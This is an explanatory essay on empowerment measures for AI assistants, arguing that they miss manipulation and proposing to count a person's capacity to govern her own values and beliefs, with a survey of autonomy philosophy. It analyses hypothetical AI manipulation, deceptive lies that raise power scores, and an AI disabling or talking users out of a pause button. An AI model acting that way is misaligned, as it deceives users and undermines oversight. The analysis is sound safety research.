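# Extending empowerment to people's capacity over their own preferences and beliefs

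## What is empowerment, and what would the extension add?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can determine what happens next. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures. From the mid-2010s, researchers began proposing AI assistants that try to raise the empowerment of the people they work for. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to find out what a person wants. However, it can still change what she wants or believes, and the usual measures leave that out. A proposed extension would count a person's capacity to govern her own values and beliefs as part of her empowerment, so that manipulating her would lower the score.

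### Control, in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity behind many particular drives. A bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank and a person with more money can each do more. Counting the available actions doesn't capture this. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, points out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if it always perceives the same result. An agent that can reliably bring about two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. So the measure has to count the results an agent can bring about and tell apart, with a deduction when its actions don't produce them reliably.

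Information theory, the mathematics of communication, already had a tool for this. A sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets something out, possibly garbled. Mutual information is the number of bits that the received signal carries, on average, about the sent one. That number depends on how the sender uses the channel. Channel capacity is the largest value it can take over all ways of using it, which makes capacity a property of the channel alone. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as the channel, with the agent's actions going in and its own later sensor reading coming out:

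$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after those actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences.

For example, Nadia steps into a lift with four buttons, each of which reliably takes her to a different floor. Mutual information is the uncertainty about her arrival floor before anyone knows which button she pressed, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If she presses all four buttons equally often, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and knowing the button removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a fault then sends the lift to the lobby whichever button she presses, she still has four buttons, but her empowerment is 0 bits because the arrival floor no longer depends on her choice.

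| What the buttons do | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own floor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each works nine times in ten, and otherwise leads to one of the other three floors at random | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| Two lead to the first floor, two to the second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All lead to the lobby | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each leads to a random floor | 2 | 2 | 0 |

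In the bottom row, Nadia might end up on any of four floors, but nothing she does affects which one.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whatever it chooses to do, because the formula takes a maximum. In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the distribution of actions that achieves this maximum is different from the distribution of actions the agent actually takes. Nadia's empowerment is 2 bits even if she rides to the third floor every working day.

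The 2005 definition also counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Many later authors instead measure the agent's influence on states of the world. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on an AI forum, gives a reason: an agent seeking control over its sensor readings could do very well by standing in front of a mirror.

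The companion paper also works out a richer case, in which an agent on an open grid senses its own position and can step in four directions or stay put. After five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Placing a pushable box nearby raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now also decide where the box ends up. If the agent can't perceive the box, its empowerment falls back to 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

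### Why give this objective to an assistant?

The standard way to build an assistant is to have it infer from a person's actions what she wants, then help her get it. That inference can go wrong. Myers and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people act inconsistently, sometimes don't know their own goals, and change their minds. An assistant that raises empowerment skips the inference. It tries to leave the person able to do many things and lets her pick.

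In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must preserve itself. To follow those rules, a robot has to understand words like "harm", but it can calculate empowerment, a channel capacity, using only a model of what actions lead to. In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. When she is close enough to want to pass, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises her empowerment moves there. It needs no programmed rule about lasers and no information about where she is heading. Salge and Polani did not present this as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they named the time horizon as a critical limit. A calculation that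 covers only a few steps ahead will count a restriction as a loss even if it brings benefits years later, as an environmental law might.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach with real users. In its opening illustration, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses her goal may guess B and open the wrong door. The empowering robot opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for her, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

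They then ran a simulation in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person at the centre of a grid. A helper that guessed her goal from a list of two, one of them correct, freed her every time. When the true goal was missing from the list, it succeeded 55% of the time, partly because it sometimes pushed a block on top of the place she wanted to reach. The empowering helper succeeded every time without a list, but she took 4.8 steps on average to reach her goal, compared with 2.57 when the guessing helper had the true goal on its list.

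Twenty people also played a lunar landing game with a software copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that had an empowerment bonus in its reward. The bonus measured the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights, a rough proxy used because true channel capacity takes too long to compute during play. Du and colleagues also report a failure that is a reason for caution about the whole approach. When the bonus is too large, the copilot overrides the player and hovers, because staying in the air keeps the lander's options open.

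To scale up, Myers and colleagues had to use a different quantity, "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how she actually behaves, without maximizing over the ways she could behave. It is much easier to estimate from data, but it means something different, since a Nadia who always rides to the third floor now scores zero. They trained assistants with it in a cooperative cooking game, and proved that over long enough horizons it gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real people's goals are not, so the theorem is better read as a sanity check than as a guarantee.

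In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They reasoned that a programmer writing boilerplate has little empowerment at that moment, because anyone could predict what she will type. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. To build the training data, they had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was in programs written by people, and kept the longest stretch whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. In an 18-person study, participants preferred the resulting assistant 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often than the comparison system's, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

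More recent papers are more cautious. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander to the grid and found that an assistant serving one person reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) argues that channel capacity has no clear link to achieving goals, and instead proposes goal-based power, which measures how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how the two measures relate, but does not claim that either is a safe objective by itself.

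### Preferences, values, beliefs and endorsement

In the lift, laser room and code editor examples, empowerment means control over things outside the person's head. Extending it to the person's own preferences and beliefs requires some terms, defined below using the example of Nadia's lunch.

In the canteen today she ranks the lentil soup above the beef burger. That ranking of particular options is a preference. It depends partly on her conviction that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a meal. This conviction is a value, a lasting standard for judging options, and she also applies it to shoes and elections. Her ranking also depends on her belief that the canteen buys its beef from a farm that treats its cattle badly. If she learns that the canteen has changed supplier, her preference may flip while her value stays the same.

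A person endorses a value or belief she holds when she approves of it on reflection. Nadia endorses her concern for animals. But she also judges meals by whether they will keep her thin, a standard she picked up from classmates at fourteen and would be glad to lose. This standard is one of her values because it guides what she chooses to eat most days, but she does not endorse it.

Reflective self-governance is the capacity to form, revise and endorse one's own values and beliefs. Nadia exercises it when she checks the story about the farm, or asks herself whether thinness should affect what she eats for lunch at all. Philosophers give different accounts of autonomy because they disagree about what this capacity consists of.

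A working definition of manipulation is influence on what someone wants or believes that bypasses or weakens her capacity to judge that influence. It is disputed whether this can be made precise, but clear cases are easy enough to recognise. If an assistant truthfully tells Nadia about the new supplier, it gives her something to weigh. But suppose it has learned that she orders whatever she last saw advertised when she is exhausted, and it shows her burgers at the end of every double shift. That is manipulation, even though she may eat the burger in both cases and her menu is as long as before.

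### The proposed extension

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The essay then asks whether such an AI would try to change people's minds and values. It partly concedes that it would, since "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" looks like an easy gain, but argues that such changes would probably serve people's long-term interests. One commenter objected that an AI with this goal would not particularly care about a person keeping her own idiosyncratic values "as opposed to getting brainwashed or whatever". The author replied that a superhuman AI could create wealth for her more effectively than it could brainwash her into creating it. That may well be true of wealth, but her protection then depends on persuasion being less efficient.

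The extension would build the protection into the measure by counting a person's capacity to form, examine, revise and endorse her own values and beliefs as part of her power. Manipulation would then reduce her power even if every button, door and dish remained available to her, and an assistant that aims to raise her power would have an incentive to preserve or strengthen this capacity. The assistant could still change Nadia's mind. Telling her about the supplier would not lower her score on the extended measure, but showing her the advertisements at the end of a double shift would.

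In their original definition of empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues remark in passing that, for an agent with memory, the receiving end of the channel could include that memory. Empowerment would then count an action's effects inside the agent as well as outside. But self-governance requires more than the ability to change one's internal state. Someone who could scramble her own memories at will, in many distinguishable ways, would have a high channel capacity into her own head but very little control over her values.

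The proposal may be circular, because saying which influences weaken a person's capacity to judge seems to require an account of manipulation, which the capacity was meant to explain. It may also lead to paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for her own good. An assistant with the job of protecting Nadia's judgement might start to overrule it.

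## Why do ordinary empowerment measures miss manipulation?

Of the current measures, goal-based power should be the most likely to register manipulation, because its formula includes goals and already allows for people's mistakes and false beliefs. It is therefore a good measure to examine to see why an assistant can change what a person wants without lowering her score.

### Goal-based power, step by step

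Heitzig and Potham begin with a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, namely those in which she would have what she was after. For each goal $g$, the AI estimates her capability $C$, which is how well she would do if that goal were hers:

$$C^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

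Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts for delay. If the world reaches a final state outside the goal, $C$ is 0. Applying the rule repeatedly makes $C$ the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced slightly for each step it takes her.

To work out that average, the AI has to predict her likely actions for a given goal, using a model of human behaviour. The model can include her slips, habits and wrong guesses about what other people will do.

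Her individual power $I$ then combines her capabilities over the whole list:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The logarithm gives a result in bits, so someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham think that a person choosing between two sure outcomes has more power than a person choosing between two coin tosses, but a plain sum would give both the same score. They suggest $\zeta = 2$, partly for symmetry. With that value, Nadia has 2 bits when every button in her four-floor lift works, and would have −2 bits if every button took her to a random floor.

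The AI has no beliefs about which of the possible goals a person actually has. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change, that their behaviour doesn't settle what those goals are, and that predictions about them will always be uncertain. They also want to explore whether an AI that never guesses people's goals can be useful as well as safe. So they require that a person's power depend only on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, with no extra weight for the goals she actually has.

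An AI scored on Nadia's chance of reaching her actual goal could do well by talking her into wanting whatever was easiest to supply. Goal-based power has the advantage of not rewarding this manipulation, but it doesn't penalize it either.

### Four goals on a Sunday

Nadia has a free Sunday. She might want to go to the swimming pool, the library, the cinema or her sister's flat, and a different bus goes to each. To keep the arithmetic simple, take $\zeta = 2$ and leave out both the discount for delay and the state she starts in. (Counting the starting state as a fifth goal, already reached, would turn 2 bits into 2.32 and 0 bits into 1, with the same pattern.)

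| What the assistant does | Chance of reaching each goal if she wanted it | Sum of squares | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gets every bus cancelled except the one to the cinema | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives her a false timetable, so that she makes it only half the time | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Persuades her to want only the cinema | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |

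Nadia goes to the cinema every Sunday whether the buses are cancelled or the assistant persuades her to go. The cancellations reduce her empowerment by 2 bits, but persuasion leaves it unchanged, because the bus would still take her to the pool if she wanted to go there. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits whether the assistant persuades her by lending her a good book on film history or by showing her trailers whenever she comes off a double shift too tired to think.

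So these measures detect false beliefs when they make a person less able to reach her goals, but they don't detect changes to the goals themselves. They therefore miss many ordinary lies. If the assistant falsely tells Nadia that the canteen's beef comes from a cruel farm, she will stop wanting the burger, but she can still get every dish on the menu. If the measure treats the dishes as her possible goals, the lie doesn't lower her measured empowerment.

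But ordinary empowerment measures do detect some manipulation. Suppose the trailers left her with a compulsion, so that she set out for the pool and ended up at the cinema anyway. A behaviour model that included the compulsion would give her a lower capability for reaching the pool, so her measured power would fall. The measures miss the cases where she pursues her new goal as competently as she pursued the old one.

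Letting the AI learn Nadia's goals doesn't obviously help. Heitzig and Potham mention an intermediate option in which the AI starts out ignorant of a person's goals, forms beliefs about them by watching her, and weights them accordingly. Suppose Nadia is sure to reach the cinema but has only an even chance of reaching each of the other three places. With equal weights, the average of her squared chances is 0.44. If the AI persuades her to care only about the cinema and then shifts all its weight there, the average rises to 1, a gain of about 1.2 bits. An AI that scored the future using the weights it expected to have by then would now have a reason to persuade her.

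### How such an AI would behave

Elsewhere, Heitzig and Potham use the behaviour model to derive several predictions that a simple channel-capacity maximiser wouldn't match, and most of them are attractive.

Offering a person more options puts more goals within her reach but also gives her more chances to pick the wrong thing. With $\zeta = 2$, if she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, the AI will offer her around six. It will also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. If a person makes a mistake one time in ten and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay, the best policy is to ask once, which raises her capability for what she ordered from 0.89 to 0.96 by the paper's formula. The AI will commit in advance to particular ways of responding to commands, because people plan better when they know what it will do. It is also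 expected to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to use them.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because a person who destroys the AI loses its help for good. It usually leaves the pause button working, because being able to pause the AI is part of her power. In a numerical example where she has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance of her pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

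Ordinary empowerment measures treat the chance that a person will use an option as fixed, but an assistant that can talk could change it. If Nadia would press pause one time in five, the AI in this example does best to disable the button. If it could talk her down to one time in twenty, it would do better still by leaving the button on, because she would keep the option but rarely use it. The AI would then gain by changing her mind, and her measured power would go up.

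### False beliefs that raise the total

Heitzig and Potham warn of a related problem, that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lower the total score it tries to keep high over time. The AI serves many people, so it computes this total by combining their individual scores, giving most weight to whoever has least. At one natural setting, if two people each start with 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for the other dropping to zero.

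Sometimes people's expectations of each other lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose ten households share a well during a drought. Each would ration if it thought the others were rationing, but each expects the others to cheat, so they all take what they can and the well runs dry. An AI could tell every household that the other nine have already cut back. This is a lie when the AI tells it, but it may become true by evening if the households believe it and start rationing. In other cases the lie never becomes true, and the AI has to keep it going.

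Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already given the same warning in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In both papers they add that such effects occur only when they raise people's total power, so it isn't clear to them that the effects are undesirable. They still suggest penalising the AI according to how far people's expectations about each other differ from its own predictions. This would give it an incentive to tell people what it really expects their neighbours to do, instead of lying about them.

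The penalty would probably prevent the lie about the well. But it covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so it would miss the false bus timetable, the story about the cruel farm, and any change in goals. It also depends on what a person ends up believing, not how they came to believe it. An AI could therefore lower its penalty by bullying people into agreeing with its forecasts, including the wrong ones.

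Heitzig and Potham also include a more general safeguard. They expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. This sensible precaution reduces the pressure on whatever the measure leaves out, but it doesn't give the AI any reason to protect a person's judgement in particular.

### The same gap in channel capacity

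Channel capacity misses manipulation for the simpler reason that it does not depend on how a person actually chooses. It therefore stays the same when an assistant changes only how she chooses.

Channel capacity also misses deception that goal-based power would catch. Suppose the assistant reshuffles the labels beside the buttons every morning, so that each label is right only half the time. Each button still goes reliably to its own floor, so the capacity is still 2 bits. But Nadia now reaches the floor she wants on only half her trips, and her goal-based power is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a simple one-step choice, with $\zeta = 1$, goal-based power is never less than channel capacity if the person is fully rational. The guarantee fails once she makes mistakes, which channel capacity in effect ignores.

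Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives an extreme example. Anyone could type a sequence of keystrokes today that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive capacity calculation counts that money as already theirs because it ignores whether they could work out what to type.

The "effective empowerment" of Myers and colleagues falls when a person's goals narrow, but it falls just as far whether an assistant manipulated her or she made up her own mind after years of careful thought. An assistant trained hard to maximize it would therefore have a reason to keep her undecided. The measure also doesn't change if the assistant swaps one of her several goals for another.

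### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell knows about the technical problems and still thinks empowerment is close to a complete objective. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any long-term goal calls for the same means, such as knowledge, money, health, influence and staying alive. An AI doesn't have to know what Nadia will want in thirty years if the best preparation is much the same whatever she wants. In the discussion under the essay, he says that as a planner gives more weight to the distant future, planning for a person's power converges to planning for her true values, at least for a wide class of values.

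He also thinks the engineering change would be small. A capable AI will need models of other people and some way to estimate its own empowerment. Applying that method to its models of other people would turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one. The "almost" in the title refers to short-term pleasures, like an expensive dinner eaten alone, which use up a person's means without adding to them. For those, he would have the AI learn what people like.

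Cannell concedes that such an AI might also alter people's minds. He isn't convinced that it would talk them out of socialising or video games, because much of what people call fun builds their abilities. He also thinks that early on the AI would do better to improve itself than to improve people. Later, he thinks, human minds could become the bottleneck, and the AI would then try to change some aspects of them.

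Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged Cannell with two cases. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her to want more power, and from Tuesday onwards she gathers more resources for herself. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish the two. In his reply about efficiency, Cannell only predicts which plan would win, and the formula still doesn't penalize the brainwashing.

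Another commenter compared people's values to rivers that all run into one ocean. He argued that an AI that wanted him powerful would prefer that he not spend his power on anything, and would have an incentive to persuade him to want power for its own sake. By his argument, a sadist would end up wanting the same thing. Cannell replied that the AI "has no incentive to change your long term utility function", meaning what a person ultimately values.

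The Sunday example supports Cannell up to a point. Nadia has 2 bits of empowerment whatever she wants, so the AI gains nothing by changing her goal. But this holds only while her choices don't affect how much power she has left. People give up power all the time when they buy dinner, have children or chain themselves to trees in protest, and Nadia would keep more options open if she did none of this. Cannell concedes part of this. He accepts that the AI might have reason to change a person's discount rate, which is how strongly she favours the present over the future, but he considers that a minor alteration. That is hard to accept, because someone whom an AI had talked into always saving and never spending would live a very different life.

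Four years later, Byrnes (2026) argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that manipulation may have no precise definition. As part of that argument, Byrnes criticised Cannell for passing too quickly over how easily others can change what people want. Cannell agreed in the comments that this complicates any approach to aligning AI, and added that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated". He said an AI working to empower people could find that manipulating them was the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He compared this to the relationship between parents and children, and said any approach would face the same trade-off.

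One of the measure's strongest advocates concedes this, which settles whether the gap exists. The comparison with parents does little to excuse it. A parent who tricks a toddler into wearing a coat usually wants the child to grow up and judge the weather for herself, but nothing in an empowerment score corresponds to that later stage.

### Do wide options let people recover?

A defender can admit all this and say that it matters less than it seems, because people often get over bad influences if they still have other options. The assistant may have talked Nadia into spending every Sunday at the cinema, but she can still go swimming when the enthusiasm wears off. An AI that maximises her options has to keep the pool available because she might want it one day. Cannell makes this point when he says that empowerment serves even values that change arbitrarily. Heitzig and Potham likewise assume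 in their 2025 paper that a person's goals might change at any time. In the paper's small simulation, the AI fetched a key, unlocked a door and then moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

The defence is stronger than it first looks, because a person's reachable goals include ways to recover from manipulation, such as visiting a sceptical sister, reading the other side of an argument, or switching the assistant off for a month. Cults and abusive partners usually isolate people, which leaves them with fewer reachable goals. An AI with this objective would therefore be penalised for isolating Nadia, but not for persuading her.

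This seems right for passing influences. If the assistant's advertising gets Nadia to eat a burger on Tuesday and she regrets it on Wednesday, she mostly needs to still have the same options.

Recovering from manipulation takes a motive as well as an opportunity. The bus to her sister's flat is useful to Nadia only if she wants to take it, and a thorough manipulator would try to weaken that wish. It could persuade her that her sister is jealous, or that people who keep re-examining their choices are never happy. Capability is her chance of success if she had the goal, so the formula leaves out her chance of ever coming to have it. She is left with 2 bits whether the influence wears off in a week or lasts for the rest of her life.

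Planning further ahead doesn't fix this, because the AI also has to forecast what Nadia will do. The 2025 paper has the AI average over goals that are redrawn at random, each equally likely. In that forecast, Nadia is as likely to want the pool next Sunday as the cinema, whatever the assistant has done to her in the meantime. The model therefore assumes that she recovers from manipulation, which is false if the manipulation succeeds. If the AI instead forecasts from her actual behavior, the problem with the pause button comes back, and the AI scores higher if Nadia never wants to use up her power or interrupt the AI.

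Time also weakens the defence. The pool may still be open when she is sixty, but she can't get back the thirty years of Sundays. Wide options would protect her only if she were likely to question what she wants while she still had time to act on the answer, and neither measure includes a term for that likelihood.

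## What is the capacity to govern one's own values?

Philosophers usually discuss what these measures leave out as autonomy, or self-rule. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into agency and authenticity. Agency is being able to act on one's beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Authenticity is holding beliefs and values that are one's own, not the product of manipulation or distortion. Channel capacity and goal-based power both measure agency but not authenticity.

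The same gap appears in research on women's empowerment. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* gives the example of a woman with an abusive husband who wants to please him but also wants to stop being a pleaser. A measure of her outward power can't capture her wish to stop, because that wish is about her own desires.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt built a theory on such wishes in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses a person's "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.

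A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. This is a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire. But he doesn't want to act on the craving, and he may take precautions against ever getting the drug. When people want a particular desire to determine what they do, they have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

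Frankfurt then imagines two addicts with the same physical addiction, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers which of his desires he would like to win or whether they are worth having.

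According to Frankfurt, a person has freedom of the will if she is free to want what she wants to want. This differs from freedom of action. An animal can run in any direction it likes without having free will, and someone who has lost her freedom of action without knowing it can still form her desires as freely as before. If every bus in Nadia's town stopped running overnight, her power would collapse, but until she found out, she could make up her mind about Sunday as freely as ever. The assistant's film trailers had the opposite effect, so even a more precise measure of her options wouldn't measure her self-governance.

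For Frankfurt, then, the capacity is the ability to favour one of one's desires over others and have it prevail. The choice need not be wise, since he allows that people may form second-order volitions with no serious thought about what is at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes the objection that these volitions may also come from somebody else, such as a hypnotist. This objection has led some philosophers to look at the history of a desire as well.

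### From a match between desires to a set of skills

Gerald Dworkin, who developed Frankfurt's idea into a theory of autonomy, at first held that a person was autonomous if she identified with the desires that moved her and nobody had interfered with how she came to identify with them. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and preferences, and either to identify with them or to change them in the light of higher-order ones (quoted in Vice's 1999 thesis on Dworkin's theory, *Personal Autonomy*). He changed the definition because brainwashing and manipulation damage a person's ability to accept or reject her desires, and this concerned him more than which desires she currently accepts.

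The change matters for an AI assistant. If its score depended on whether Nadia approved of her desires, the assistant could raise the score by talking her into approving of them. Under the 1988 definition, her approval would add nothing to the score unless she was also able to withhold it.

Vice thinks Dworkin gave up too much, because a capacity that someone never exercises gives her no control over her life. Her example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*. Isabel has intelligence, good intentions and ample resources, but other people prevent her from directing her own life. She would still count as autonomous on the 1988 definition. Vice concludes that autonomy must be an actual condition of a person, consisting of searching reflection and the competence to act on its results.

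Vice also objects that Dworkin's account is content-neutral, meaning that it judges how a person holds her values and not which values they are. She argues that some values interfere with autonomy because of their content. Her example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who has made loyal service his ideal. She may be right about Stevens, but the principle would be risky to give an assistant, because the assistant would then need a list of values that nobody could hold autonomously.

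Diana Meyers argues in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989) that people run their lives autonomously when they use skills to find out what they feel and want (self-discovery), decide what sort of person to be (self-definition), and carry out that decision (self-direction). This takes introspection, imagination, memory, reasoning and the courage to resist pressure. People learn these skills, largely from one another, and can be better or worse at them. Meyers also rejects Frankfurt's ideal of a person who stands wholeheartedly behind one desire. She thinks the unified, decision-making self is only one aspect of a person, who is also divided, social, embodied and partly unconscious. Someone who remains ambivalent may therefore still be exercising her autonomy well.

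Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, uses Meyers's account to develop a model of autonomy based on dialogue. If people work out what they value partly by talking to others, then cancelling the bus to Nadia's sister's flat would remove both a reachable goal and one of the ways Nadia works out what she values.

The political philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be in a decent society. They include health, play, control over one's surroundings and practical reason. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes practical reason as the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. She gives it a special place because it shapes how people use the other capabilities. If a well-fed person has no part in planning her own life, more food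 can't make up for that.

Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities plus circumstances in which she can use them. A woman who can think clearly about religion but would go to prison for leaving her religion has only the internal capability. The distinction answers part of Vice's objection, since Isabel's circumstances keep her from having the combined capability. Nussbaum would have governments secure combined capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. For example, someone with plenty of food may choose to fast.

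Of these accounts, Nussbaum's fits empowerment most easily, because it treats thinking about one's life as one of the things a person has the power to do. But her description is brief. Meyers says much more about what someone with this power can do, and anyone designing a measure would need that detail.

### Forming, revising and endorsing

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, to revise them if there seems to be reason to, and to act on those one endorses. This definition barely addresses how people come to care about something new.

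*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) argues that reflection and approval can't produce a new value, because people assess themselves using the values they already have. Suppose a feminist concludes that, given her other commitments, she ought to care about a political campaign. She now has a new opinion about what she should value, but she may still find the campaign boring.

She could set out to change herself, but people who do this by joining a gym in the hope of acquiring a taste for exercise are only acting on the value they already place on health. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the person's old ones, she is working out the implications of who she already was, and if it doesn't, she seems not to have brought it about herself.

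Callard's answer to the dilemma is aspiration, in which someone acts on a partial grasp of a good that she can't yet fully appreciate. Say Nadia joins a poetry class. She doesn't enjoy most of the poems, but she suspects that the people who love them see something she doesn't. Her current preferences don't justify giving up the evenings. She tries to read a poem well without quite knowing what that involves, and she always wants to be further along than she is. On Callard's account, Nadia measures her progress against the reader she is trying to become, so the standard comes from her future values. The work is still her own, and her teacher can only help with it.

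Aspiration is hard to assess with any test based on approval because, as Callard points out, an aspirant neither identifies with the outlook she is trying to acquire nor feels alienated from it. An assistant that asked Nadia to justify each class by what she wants now would probably talk her out of going, and she would lose a value she had partly acquired. So the ability to form values needs its own protection, including for people who can't yet explain what they are doing.

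People can also govern their beliefs. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* lists beliefs and ways of deliberating, along with values and desires, among the things a person can govern in herself. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, William Ratoff (2024) argues that people have a right to form their attitudes, including beliefs, desires and intentions, in the light of reasons. He imagines a traveller who has decided against a COVID-19 vaccination and falls asleep in an airport, where someone uses a science-fiction device to give the traveller a desire for the vaccine. Ratoff thinks this is wrong even though the traveller comes to no harm and gains some immunity. He also thinks it is worse than using the device on the traveller's bowels, so interference with the body can't fully explain why it is wrong.

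Governing one's beliefs is only partly like governing one's values. Frankfurt's free person can want what she wants to want, but being able to believe whatever she wanted would make her very bad at finding things out. Governing one's beliefs means being able to bring them into line with the evidence, including unwelcome evidence.

| | Values | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | Nadia goes to the poetry class on a suspicion that she is missing something | She looks up where the canteen buys its beef |
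| Revising | She stops judging meals by whether they will keep her thin | She drops the story about the cruel farm when she hears of the new supplier |
| Endorsing | She thinks over her concern for animals and stands by it | She checks the news about the supplier and finds that it holds up |

A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. Someone who grew up in a closed community might examine its teachings critically but have no opportunity to encounter alternatives. Someone else might take up new causes easily but never reconsider whether the old ones were worth supporting.

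The extended measure would therefore add Nadia's ability to form new values and beliefs through reasons and experiences she can look into for herself, to change the ones she has, and to decide on reflection which to stand by. It would have to cover both the skills Meyers describes and the circumstances Nussbaum adds, such as time, information and people to talk to.

### Three people who come to love jazz

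If people can change their values, some ways of changing them will be acceptable and others won't. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposed judging a change by the process that brought it about rather than by whether the new value is better, because a change of values also changes the standard for judging it. She calls acceptable changes "legitimate", a word borrowed from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. She considers a change legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

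Ammann compares three people. Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music, and is so bored that he sleeps through parts of it. But he has an inkling that jazz has something he hasn't yet grasped, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first but ends up loving jazz as much as his friend does. He is an aspirant in Callard's sense, and he could have given up at any point.

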